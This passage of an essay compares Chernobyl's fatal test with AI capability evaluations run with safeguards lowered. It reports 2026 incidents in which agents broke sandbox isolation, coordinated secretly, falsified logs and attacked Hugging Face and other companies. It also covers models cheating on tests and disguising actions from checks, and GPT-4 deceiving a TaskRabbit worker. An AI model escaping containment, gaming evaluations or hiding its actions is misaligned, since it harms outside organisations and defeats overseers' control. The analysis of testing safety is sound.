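This evidence is useful but limited, because the figure counts reviews rather than tests and includes reviews of changes to equipment and procedures. Whether a review was adequate also doesn't determine whether a test was safe, since even an adequate review can miss a danger. The NRC didn't say how many reviews were inadequate. If one in a thousand was, there would have been at least a few every year.

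The NRC staff planned to measure the danger from tests more directly. They would search plants' event reports from 1984 onwards for human errors during equipment tests, then pick out those that had shut down a reactor, required its safety systems to operate, released radioactive material unexpectedly or left the plant in some other unacceptable state. The NRC reports no result from this search, which was among the items it declined to pursue in 2011. The staff also believed that violations of procedure were infrequent, but admitted that their extent and consequences were basically unknown.

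In the same plan, the staff also considered the danger of testing too little. They wrote that the risk of a test had not always been weighed against the risk of not testing or testing less often, and they were prepared to modify or drop some required tests. Chernobyl is evidence of both dangers, because the test that ended in the reactor's destruction was more than two years overdue.

Too few tests of RBMK reactors are on record to estimate how often such tests go wrong. Only the last of the four rundown trials went wrong, and it departed from its programme in ways that nobody has reported for the others. The trials of the fast shutdown system went as planned.

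A good record can also mislead the people who hold it. Soviet specialists told the Vienna meeting that their plants' excellent routine performance was one reason the operators were badly prepared for an abnormal state. According to the magazine report that Wilson enclosed, unit 4 ranked first in the Soviet performance figures, and some at the meeting thought this had made its operators complacent.

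## Testing AI models with their safeguards lowered, 2023 to mid-2026

A nuclear plant's staff can check a planned test against the plant's safety report, but an AI developer has no such document when it finishes training a model, because the model learns its abilities from data and some of them surprise the developer. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued that developers should therefore test for dangerous abilities during training and before release, above all in frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. They distinguished capability evaluations, which measure what harm a model could do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it would tend to do that harm.

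### How a capability evaluation works

Testers begin with a threshold, the level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a model that can help an amateur build a biological weapon. Nobody can test this directly, so testers choose a proxy. They might measure how far a volunteer gets on a difficult task with the model's help, or give the model a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen. The exam is safe and cheap, but a model could pass it and still not be much help in a laboratory.

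In computer security, the proxy can be much closer to the real activity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also runs longer simulations of a complete attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes the usual format. The model has to attack a simulated computer system to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers somewhere in it. Rules set out what the model may attack.

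A language model by itself only produces text, so the testers connect it to tools. A program passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results, which the model uses to generate its next response. A model that works this way is called an agent. The computer is inside a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the agent away from real systems.

The agent is scored on whether it finds the flag. An agent that found the answer on the internet would pass without showing any hacking skill, so AISI's staff read the records of the runs by hand before publishing a result.

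### Why testers lower the safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They may also monitor users and add classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous questions or answers. These safeguards interfere with capability evaluations, because a model that refuses to attack a system gets the same score as one that can't.

In *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023), an interview about her team's tests, Beth Barnes said that training leads models to refuse some tasks, or to claim they can't do them, whether or not they can. Testers want to know what a model would do for a user who later finds a way around its refusals, or for a thief who copies the model and trains the refusals away.

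Shevlane and colleagues recommended bringing out hidden abilities with carefully written instructions or with fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the wanted behaviour. They also wanted tests with and without the filters. As an example of a hidden ability, they cited OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its reasoning could make it perform much better.

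Testers want realistic conditions for the same reason. A model that fails with a poor browser or too little time may succeed with better tools, so testers try to supply them in advance. This conflicts with the purpose of the sandbox, since real tools and websites are outside it. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that evaluations would often expose a model to the outside world, and asked that the tests not introduce unacceptable risks.

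A reassuring result from such a test is also hard to interpret, because a model that fails to find the flag may still have the ability being tested. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. Testers who want more certainty therefore have a reason to give the next model more time and better tools, and to remove more of its safeguards.

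### The tests of GPT-4

OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts examine its GPT-4 model before releasing it in March 2023, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*. They included ARC Evals, a team that Barnes led at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The team later became METR, an independent nonprofit.

ARC Evals tested whether GPT-4 could plausibly copy itself to new servers and earn the money to pay for them on its own, if nobody tried to stop it. The testers told GPT-4 that it was running on a cloud server, explained which commands it could use, and gave it the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. They then set it individual tasks, such as using a credit card to set up a server running a copy of itself.

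When GPT-4 failed, the testers looked at how close it had come. Sometimes they corrected a mistake and let it continue, or had it suggest several actions and chose the best. They could not fine-tune the model, so these corrections stood in for improvements they thought fine-tuning could make. They also had no good way to connect it to the internet, so a person acted as its browser, clicking on what the model chose and describing the page.

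In the best-known episode, GPT-4 used a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out robots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker didn't know about the test, but a researcher was copying the messages across by hand and could have stopped at any point.

The team did not find that GPT-4 could complete the whole process on its own, but Barnes said models could already do many of its basic components.

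### The comparison with gain-of-function research

Some people who read about the tests online in March 2023 were alarmed and compared the tests to gain-of-function research, in which virologists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to study how dangerous it could become. Virologists do this work in sealed laboratories, whereas ARC Evals had used cloud servers and an unsuspecting worker. Most of these critics did not think GPT-4 itself was dangerous but worried about the precedent, because the same test on a model that could copy itself might have no safe outcome.

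ARC and its defenders answered that the tests added very little risk compared with the release of GPT-4, which OpenAI was about to go ahead with anyway, and that OpenAI's staff and some customers were already using the model with much less supervision. ARC thought that underestimating a model was a much greater danger than causing an accident while testing it, but agreed that the two risks would become harder to balance with more intelligent models and with fine-tuning.

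Two months later, Shevlane and colleagues made the comparison more precise by distinguishing fine-tuning an existing model with standard methods from work that created a dangerous ability and was original enough for an academic conference. The latter, they wrote, was arguably comparable to gain-of-function research and might need very high security and a demanding risk assessment. By that standard the GPT-4 tests were not gain-of-function research. But the paper also warned that a poorly managed test of whether a model can copy itself "could end in actual proliferation", and this could happen without any original research.

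ARC's defence can be written as a simple inequality. Let p be the chance that releasing the model causes serious harm, q the share of those cases that the test would detect in time to prevent, and r the chance that the test itself causes such harm. Without the test the risk is p. With it, the risk is about r + (1 − q)·p, so the test makes things safer if

r < q·p

The defenders of the GPT-4 tests mostly argued that r, the risk of the test, was much smaller than p, the risk of the release. This is not quite enough, because the test's benefit also depends on q, the share of bad outcomes it would prevent. If the release carries a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the test would prevent one in ten of the bad outcomes, the test's risk has to be below 1 in 10,000. If the developer would release the model whatever the result, q is zero and even a very small risk isn't worth taking.

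For GPT-4 the condition was probably met, since a person stood between the model and nearly everything it did. The defence is weaker when a developer tests a model it has no immediate plans to release, because there is no public release to compare the test with. Use inside the company still carries some risk, and Barnes thought it could be almost as dangerous as release to everyone. But the test may be the first time anyone has given the model tools and a reason to attack something.

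Long runs without supervision raise r directly. In 2023 a researcher could read each message before sending it. An agent that works for days can take far more actions than anyone could check in advance, and its supervisor may be another program.

The comparison is also misleading if the public will only ever use the model with its safeguards on, because p then describes a safer system than the one in the sandbox. Barnes recognised part of this problem, saying that in some cases "we might be the main people fine-tuning for nefariousness". For those cases she proposed harmless substitutes. For instance, to find out whether training can remove a hidden bad habit, testers could teach a model to make snide remarks in its private reasoning instead of teaching it to deceive. ARC Evals was also setting up a safety oversight board, and the team would have to justify its experiments to the board beforehand.

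Researchers can use a substitute to study how training affects behaviour, but not to measure how well a model can attack computer systems, because that test has to bring out the dangerous skill itself.

### How often models cheat

By 2026, testers had measured how often models break the rules of such tests. AISI defined cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that was outside the scope of the task or explicitly forbidden by the rules. A language model read the full record of each run and flagged attempts to cheat. The testers had not prompted any of the models to cheat.

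The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate at which each model tried to cheat, and Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model. Multiplying each rate by 475 gives the number of runs in which that model tried to cheat.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Share of 475 runs |
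| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 37 | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, each rate is uncertain by two or three percentage points in either direction. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is probably real, but neighbouring models can't be ranked with confidence. The uncertainty is larger if the runs repeat the same tasks, which seems likely because 475 is exactly five attempts at each of 95 tasks. AISI found no clear trend with capability and thought the details of each model's training mattered a great deal.

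These rates measure cheating, not escape from the sandbox. Cheating includes searching the internet for a solution and probing the scoring software, but some attempts were more serious. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's models mostly attacked systems other than the target or searched the internet, while Anthropic's mostly tried to get around the sandbox's restrictions. AISI treats the rates as minimums because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

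If the runs were independent, a model with the lowest rate in the table, 8 per cent, would have about a 90 per cent chance of trying to cheat at least once in 30 runs. Anyone who runs a large evaluation should therefore expect attempts, and the safety of the test depends on what happens when a model makes one.

In one of AISI's own tests, staff accidentally made a cyber task impossible to solve by misconfiguring it. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information, but AISI wrote that it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

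When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning they wrote while working was also an unreliable guide to what they had done. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 gave no reasoning for the action in 87 per cent of its cheating cases, and that in 40 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases the reasoning showed no sign of anything unauthorised. In other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

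AISI cautioned that "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive, and some models may have misunderstood the rules. A model's intention matters little for the accuracy of its score. AISI said that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating had affected its published results, but that checking for it slowed the work. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, however, significantly affected METR's evaluation of it.

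### OpenAI's long-running model

The second warning came from a developer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, described an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had been using the model internally, on a limited scale and under monitoring. About two months earlier, the company had announced that the model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture.

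Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had instructed it to post the result only to the company's internal messaging system, but the contest's instructions were to submit results publicly. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and published its result.

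OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Several later record entries cited it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The disclosure was harmless, but OpenAI could not undo it. The task was ordinary machine-learning research, which shows that a test can leave its sandbox even when its subject is harmless.

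In another case, the model tried to get private solutions that other systems had submitted to a problem. When an automated check blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing and continued. It told the user that it was avoiding the check. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was no longer enough, because each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence did not.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new evaluations from these failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged all those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

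This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. OpenAI tested a small set of situations, gave no figures, and noted that a replay doesn't always produce the same behaviour. It concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate everything, so developers also need limited, monitored use. That approach relies on the first failures being small enough to learn from and on the safeguards being on. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, they were off that month when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

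### Earlier comparisons with Chernobyl

People had compared AI with Chernobyl before these incidents, but most did not have the test in mind. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about the dangers of AI, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the head of one AI company had privately called a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. That comparison concerns only the size of the disaster and its political effect.

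*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* is an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. It describes the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A reactor that produces useful power is only about 0.65 per cent away from one that explodes, and this margin is the β in the Chernobyl calculations. Fermi's team knew about the limit in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares used the example to show how narrow a physical margin for error can be.

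For the fortieth anniversary of the accident, Ioannis Sidiropoulos, a legal consultant, drew a lesson about institutions in the Greek newspaper To Vima. He discussed the test, including its delay and the pressure on the staff, and wrote that the operators disabled safety systems to keep the experiment running. Most of those changes were within the rules and made no difference. But his concern was whether governments can keep up with AI and the electricity it uses, and he said that AI systems do not fail the way reactors do.

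*Could you have stopped Chernobyl?*, a thought experiment posted on a forum about AI risk, comes closer because it is about stopping the test. The reader is a guard outside the control room who hears an argument and has to decide whether to trust Dyatlov or the technicians who want to stop the test. But the argument may not have happened, since witnesses disagree about whether Akimov objected at all. The crew also could not see the danger in the control rods, so a guard who burst in would probably have found nobody able to tell him what was wrong.

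*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites Chernobyl as a catastrophe that happened without competitive pressure, when a badly prepared night crew mishandled a safety test. This account is close to the Soviet verdict of 1986 and leaves out the role of the control rods. The paper uses the example to make a point about careless organisations and does not suggest that safety tests of AI might themselves be dangerous.

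The only source that clearly refers to the test itself is weak. Orange Pill Wiki's *Chernobyl*, an unsigned and partly machine-written page on an AI-themed website, calls the accident the leading example of "the safety system itself as the risk". It also claims that the test, not the reactor, caused the disaster, which the evidence about the control rods contradicts. The critics of the GPT-4 tests, who had thought hardest about whether an evaluation could do harm, used a comparison from virology instead.

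## The OpenAI evaluation that reached Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gives the findings of an outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

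### What OpenAI was testing

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, a model gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to exploit it to retrieve a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to find the upper limit of a model's hacking ability, so it can decide which safeguards the model needs before release.

Two models took part in the intrusion. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents. Only a few OpenAI staff used it. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about the same size.

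OpenAI's stated purpose doesn't fit the research model well. On 21 July the company described the model as "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but in August it wrote that it had not intended to release it. Testing the model may still teach OpenAI something about its successors. But the main defence of the GPT-4 tests was that release was the greater risk, and this hardly applies to a model the public will never use.

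### Which safeguards were off

OpenAI ran the agents without most of the protections on the models its customers use. The table lists which protections were off, which were on, and what the company found afterward.

| Safeguard | During the test | What OpenAI found afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filters that block dangerous hacking requests | Off, to measure the models' full ability | They would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe |
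| Standard instructions and software that keep a model within bounds | Lighter, generic versions | The standard versions can cut attacks on out-of-scope systems more than a hundredfold |
| A second model that reviews risky actions | Absent | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs examined |
| Automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | Absent | It would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in |
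| Isolation from the internet and from other agents | On | The agents got past it |
| Security alerts on the internal network | On | They went off on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |

The need to measure full ability explains why the filters were off, but it does not explain all the other missing safeguards. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning without interfering would not have lowered any score. An instruction to leave other systems alone would have ruled out only attacks that the test was not measuring.

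The missing monitor seems to have been more an oversight than a choice. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the report, the company already monitored many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but had not extended the monitoring to these evaluations.

OpenAI's estimates of what the safeguards would have done are probably somewhat too favorable. The company made them itself, called some of the experiments preliminary, and improved its monitor using what it had learned from the incident. Wijk and his colleagues could not check the estimates because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the safeguards' effectiveness.

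With the other protections off, the test depended on isolation. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet connection, and OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. But the sandboxes shared one internal service, from which the agents could install software.

### Six weeks of warnings

The agents had got around this isolation before. On 12 May, during a training run, one of them left a message in the shared service asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission. At about that time, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the internet access.

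On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the shared service to communicate. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Late on 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage of the service, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

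OpenAI attributed the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination may have been rare, but by 5 July OpenAI staff had already seen agents exchange messages, reach the internet and take over an internal system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

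OpenAI largely accepted this. It wrote that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the messages between agents meant. An alert from a monitor on 9 or 10 July might therefore not have been enough, because someone would still have had to stop the evaluation. On 27 June, staff had traced an alarm to the right evaluation and let it run. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

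### The attack of 11 to 13 July

The new experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

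The agents on the board mostly had tasks that they could not solve. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among these. On average, each unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as each of the others. Some of the unsolved tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw in the software did not allow the attack that the task required. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

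Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it "is arguably unauthorized" and then carried on. Another held back, reasoning that it should not harm real systems, but continued when a different agent posted a message giving permission. A few refused to take part.

Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack. Many of the runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, including those of the agents coordinating the attack, and the investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July.

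### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI and the outside investigators emphasised different motives. OpenAI's report describes the agents as searching online for solutions to their tasks. Hugging Face also concluded that the intruder was looking for the answers to a test.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym was scored. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a short summary for Redwood Research that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any task. They could produce the correct flag without attacking the software. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which describes a further check that the model obtained the flag by exploiting the intended flaw. They inferred that the scorer would reject their flags and spent the next days looking for ways to deceive it. They turned to Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym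 runs that might reveal how the scorer worked.

OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had and passed, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

The outside investigators' explanation seems to fit the attack itself better. According to OpenAI's own summary, many agents continued to attack Hugging Face days after they had the right flag, which would make little sense if they were looking for answers. The search for answers probably explains how the attack began, since agents were already asking one another for test material from Hugging Face on 8 July.

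AISI's study of cheating found that AI models' written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why they act. In this case there is also a record of thousands of messages in which agents assigned work to each other, and the agents could not have coordinated without stating their aims. But the record has weaknesses, because the agents had worked out how to falsify the logs of their own actions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 logs that the investigators examined contained falsified entries. All the falsified entries the investigators noticed were small tests, but they could not rule out that they had missed others.

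The inquiry was also less independent than its title suggests. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. There was far too much material for them to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. They took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 in free use of the model. They acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

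Their inquiry supports OpenAI's account of how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July. It did not cover the warnings in May, how far the breach went or how OpenAI responded, so public information about those comes mostly from the two companies' reports about themselves.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did, and for several days neither company knew that they were both dealing with the same problem.

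| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents enter its systems; it cuts them off on the 13th | No alert on record |
| 16 July | Discloses an attack by an unknown AI system | Evaluations still running |
| 17 July | Receives an inquiry from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run |
| 20 July | Confirms that the evidence matches its own | Finds that its agents were probably responsible |
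| 21 July | | Announces its involvement |

The agents had also attacked OpenAI's own research systems, and that activity, not the Hugging Face attack, set off the alert on 19 July. While cleaning up, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had left and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some. Willison (2026) explained in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on an OpenAI conference talk, that this was how OpenAI realised the two attacks were part of one incident.

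OpenAI might have found out much later if the agents had left its own systems alone. Hugging Face had found the address of an OpenAI system during its investigation, but it had not publicly connected the attack to OpenAI.

How long the activity went unnoticed depends on the starting point. OpenAI took nine days to connect the break-in of 11 July with its own test, and the agents had been back on the internet for 11 days when the alert came. Counted from the first unauthorised internet access in May, the delay was nearly eight weeks, although someone at the company had noticed for part of that time. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, and according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the FBI knew of it before OpenAI had noticed anything.

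Hugging Face had trouble investigating the attack because of safeguards like those OpenAI had switched off. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its engineers tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse the record of more than 17,000 events, but the models' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The engineers instead used an open-weight model on their own machines.

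### The harm

The agents gained much more access than they used. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, got administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to the company's source code, but it never took effect.

Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and its published software was clean. Schneier (2026) quotes the company's later finding, in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents had opened five customer datasets, whose names suggest a connection with ExploitGym or a similar test, CyberGym. A GPT-5.6 agent copied part of a private dataset into a public one, so some data did leave the company's control.

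The agents also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used an account at another company to store files. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, and advised its users to replace theirs.

The harm was small because the agents were looking for information about a test. A Hugging Face engineer told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Someone with the same access who wanted to cause harm could have done much more damage. The investigation's scope did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

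### The pause in August

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. In August it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them against attacks, and moved staff to security and safety work.

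According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, the pause lasted two weeks, but the company did not restart its largest planned training run until 28 August, two days after it published its report. OpenAI was also being cautious because it was preparing for the hacking abilities of Astra, its next model.

The research model had learned some of the behaviour behind the incident during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for getting at hidden answers or probing the systems around them, and that they did this more over one of the training runs. Pausing that kind of training was therefore a relevant response, though two weeks is a short time to find out whether changes to it work. These findings do not settle how much of the fault lay with the model and how much with the way OpenAI ran the test.

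### Official inquiries

On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier asked in August why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the federal computer crime law. He compared the incident with the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped.

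State and federal officials started with requests for information:

- On 3 August, 15 states demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).
- On 24 August, Alabama announced a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence.
- In September, Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an investigation, and senators from both parties sent questions.
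- In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic about recent security incidents, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about its safety practices and creating a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that a community shares. He called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

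If the figure is right, the public had heard of at most a third of the incidents. However, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders. We also can't calculate a rate without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out" one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company also said it had worked constructively with the state, but California accuses it in the suit of stonewalling investigators, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

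California wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, though a court could count violations in other ways. More importantly, the state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations.

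## Other AI evaluations that reached real systems in 2026, and the changes to testing

The agents that attacked Hugging Face first had to break out of their isolation. In the other cases made public in 2026, the models already had access to the open internet. At Anthropic, Meta and Google this access was unintended, and all three companies were using the same contractor, Irregular, a Tel Aviv security firm that runs evaluations for AI developers. At the UK's AISI, staff had deliberately allowed it.

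| | Anthropic | AISI | Meta | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the test measured | Hacking ability, in capture-the-flag tasks | Hacking ability, on two simulated networks | Hacking ability | Hacking ability, against a fictional company |
| What was off, and why | Filters and monitoring against misuse, to measure full ability | The developers' filters on hacking requests, for the same reason | No public detail | No public detail |
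| Outside access intended? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Who noticed, and when | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July, in a review of old runs; the earliest incidents date from April | AISI's security team, on 28 July; the behaviour began on 25 July | First discoverer unclear; Irregular told the developers in late July | First discoverer unclear; Irregular told the developers in late July, about incidents in May |
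| Harm | Intrusions at three organisations, with access to real data at one; a harmful package ran on 15 systems | None found | Intrusion at one company, with changes to its systems according to one source | Intrusions at three companies; reportedly no information taken |

### A connection that nobody had checked

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began on 23 July, found worrying records the same day and stopped all the company's cyber evaluations. They reviewed 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet and found six in which a model had got into an outside organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations, with four of the runs involving the same one.

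All six runs used Irregular's test environment. In its instructions, Anthropic told the model it was in a simulation without internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew it until the review.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the rate is probably much higher among runs that had both an open connection and a task that could not be solved as set. Anthropic did not publish how many runs had an open connection, and most models presumably had no reason to look for one. In two of the three incidents, the model turned to the internet after it had failed to reach its fictional target. Tasks that could not be solved as set had also driven the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

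In the worst case, the fictional company in the exercise happened to have the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, collected credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

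Anthropic described the techniques as basic. The two organisations it had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything. Anthropic itself had missed the earliest incidents for about three months, and it might not have looked when it did without OpenAI's disclosure. It wrote that checking every route to the internet before the tests, or monitoring the logs live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

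### What the models did when the target looked real

Because the filters were off and the test was not isolated, little except the model's own judgement could keep the test from reaching real systems, and the three models judged differently.

Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but did not stop in any of them. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early in its run that publishing the package would be wrong if this was the real internet, then decided that it was not, partly because the date on the systems was 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged the environment. The research model continued for most of its run, then noticed that the machine it had entered had no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

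Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had given the models false information and then told them to break in. Zvi Mowshowitz argued the opposite in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*. In his view, a model fails when it attacks something it should know is real, whatever its instructions, and Claude should have realised the targets were real and alerted Anthropic.

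Anthropic's argument is strongest for the research model and weakest for Opus 4.7, which knew its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 is harder to judge. Test designers make these exercises realistic, so a convincing target is poor evidence that the target is real. But the model also used a long series of workarounds to publish its package, and Anthropic conceded that this behavior fell short of what it wanted, whatever the model believed.

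The disagreement matters less for the safety of testing than it seems. Developers run capability evaluations because they don't yet know what a model will do, so they can't rely on its good judgement to contain the test. Anthropic suggested stating in the instructions which systems are in scope, which would have taken almost no effort. It also noted that its newest model behaved best, but acknowledged that three incidents under different conditions are weak evidence of a trend.

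### One contractor, three developers

Mann first reported the Meta case in early August, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked another company and, according to one of Mann's sources, changed that company's internal systems. According to CTV News, Meta confirmed the intrusion and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave the model internet access. Meta has published much less than Anthropic, so outsiders can't tell whether the model had any sign that the target was real.

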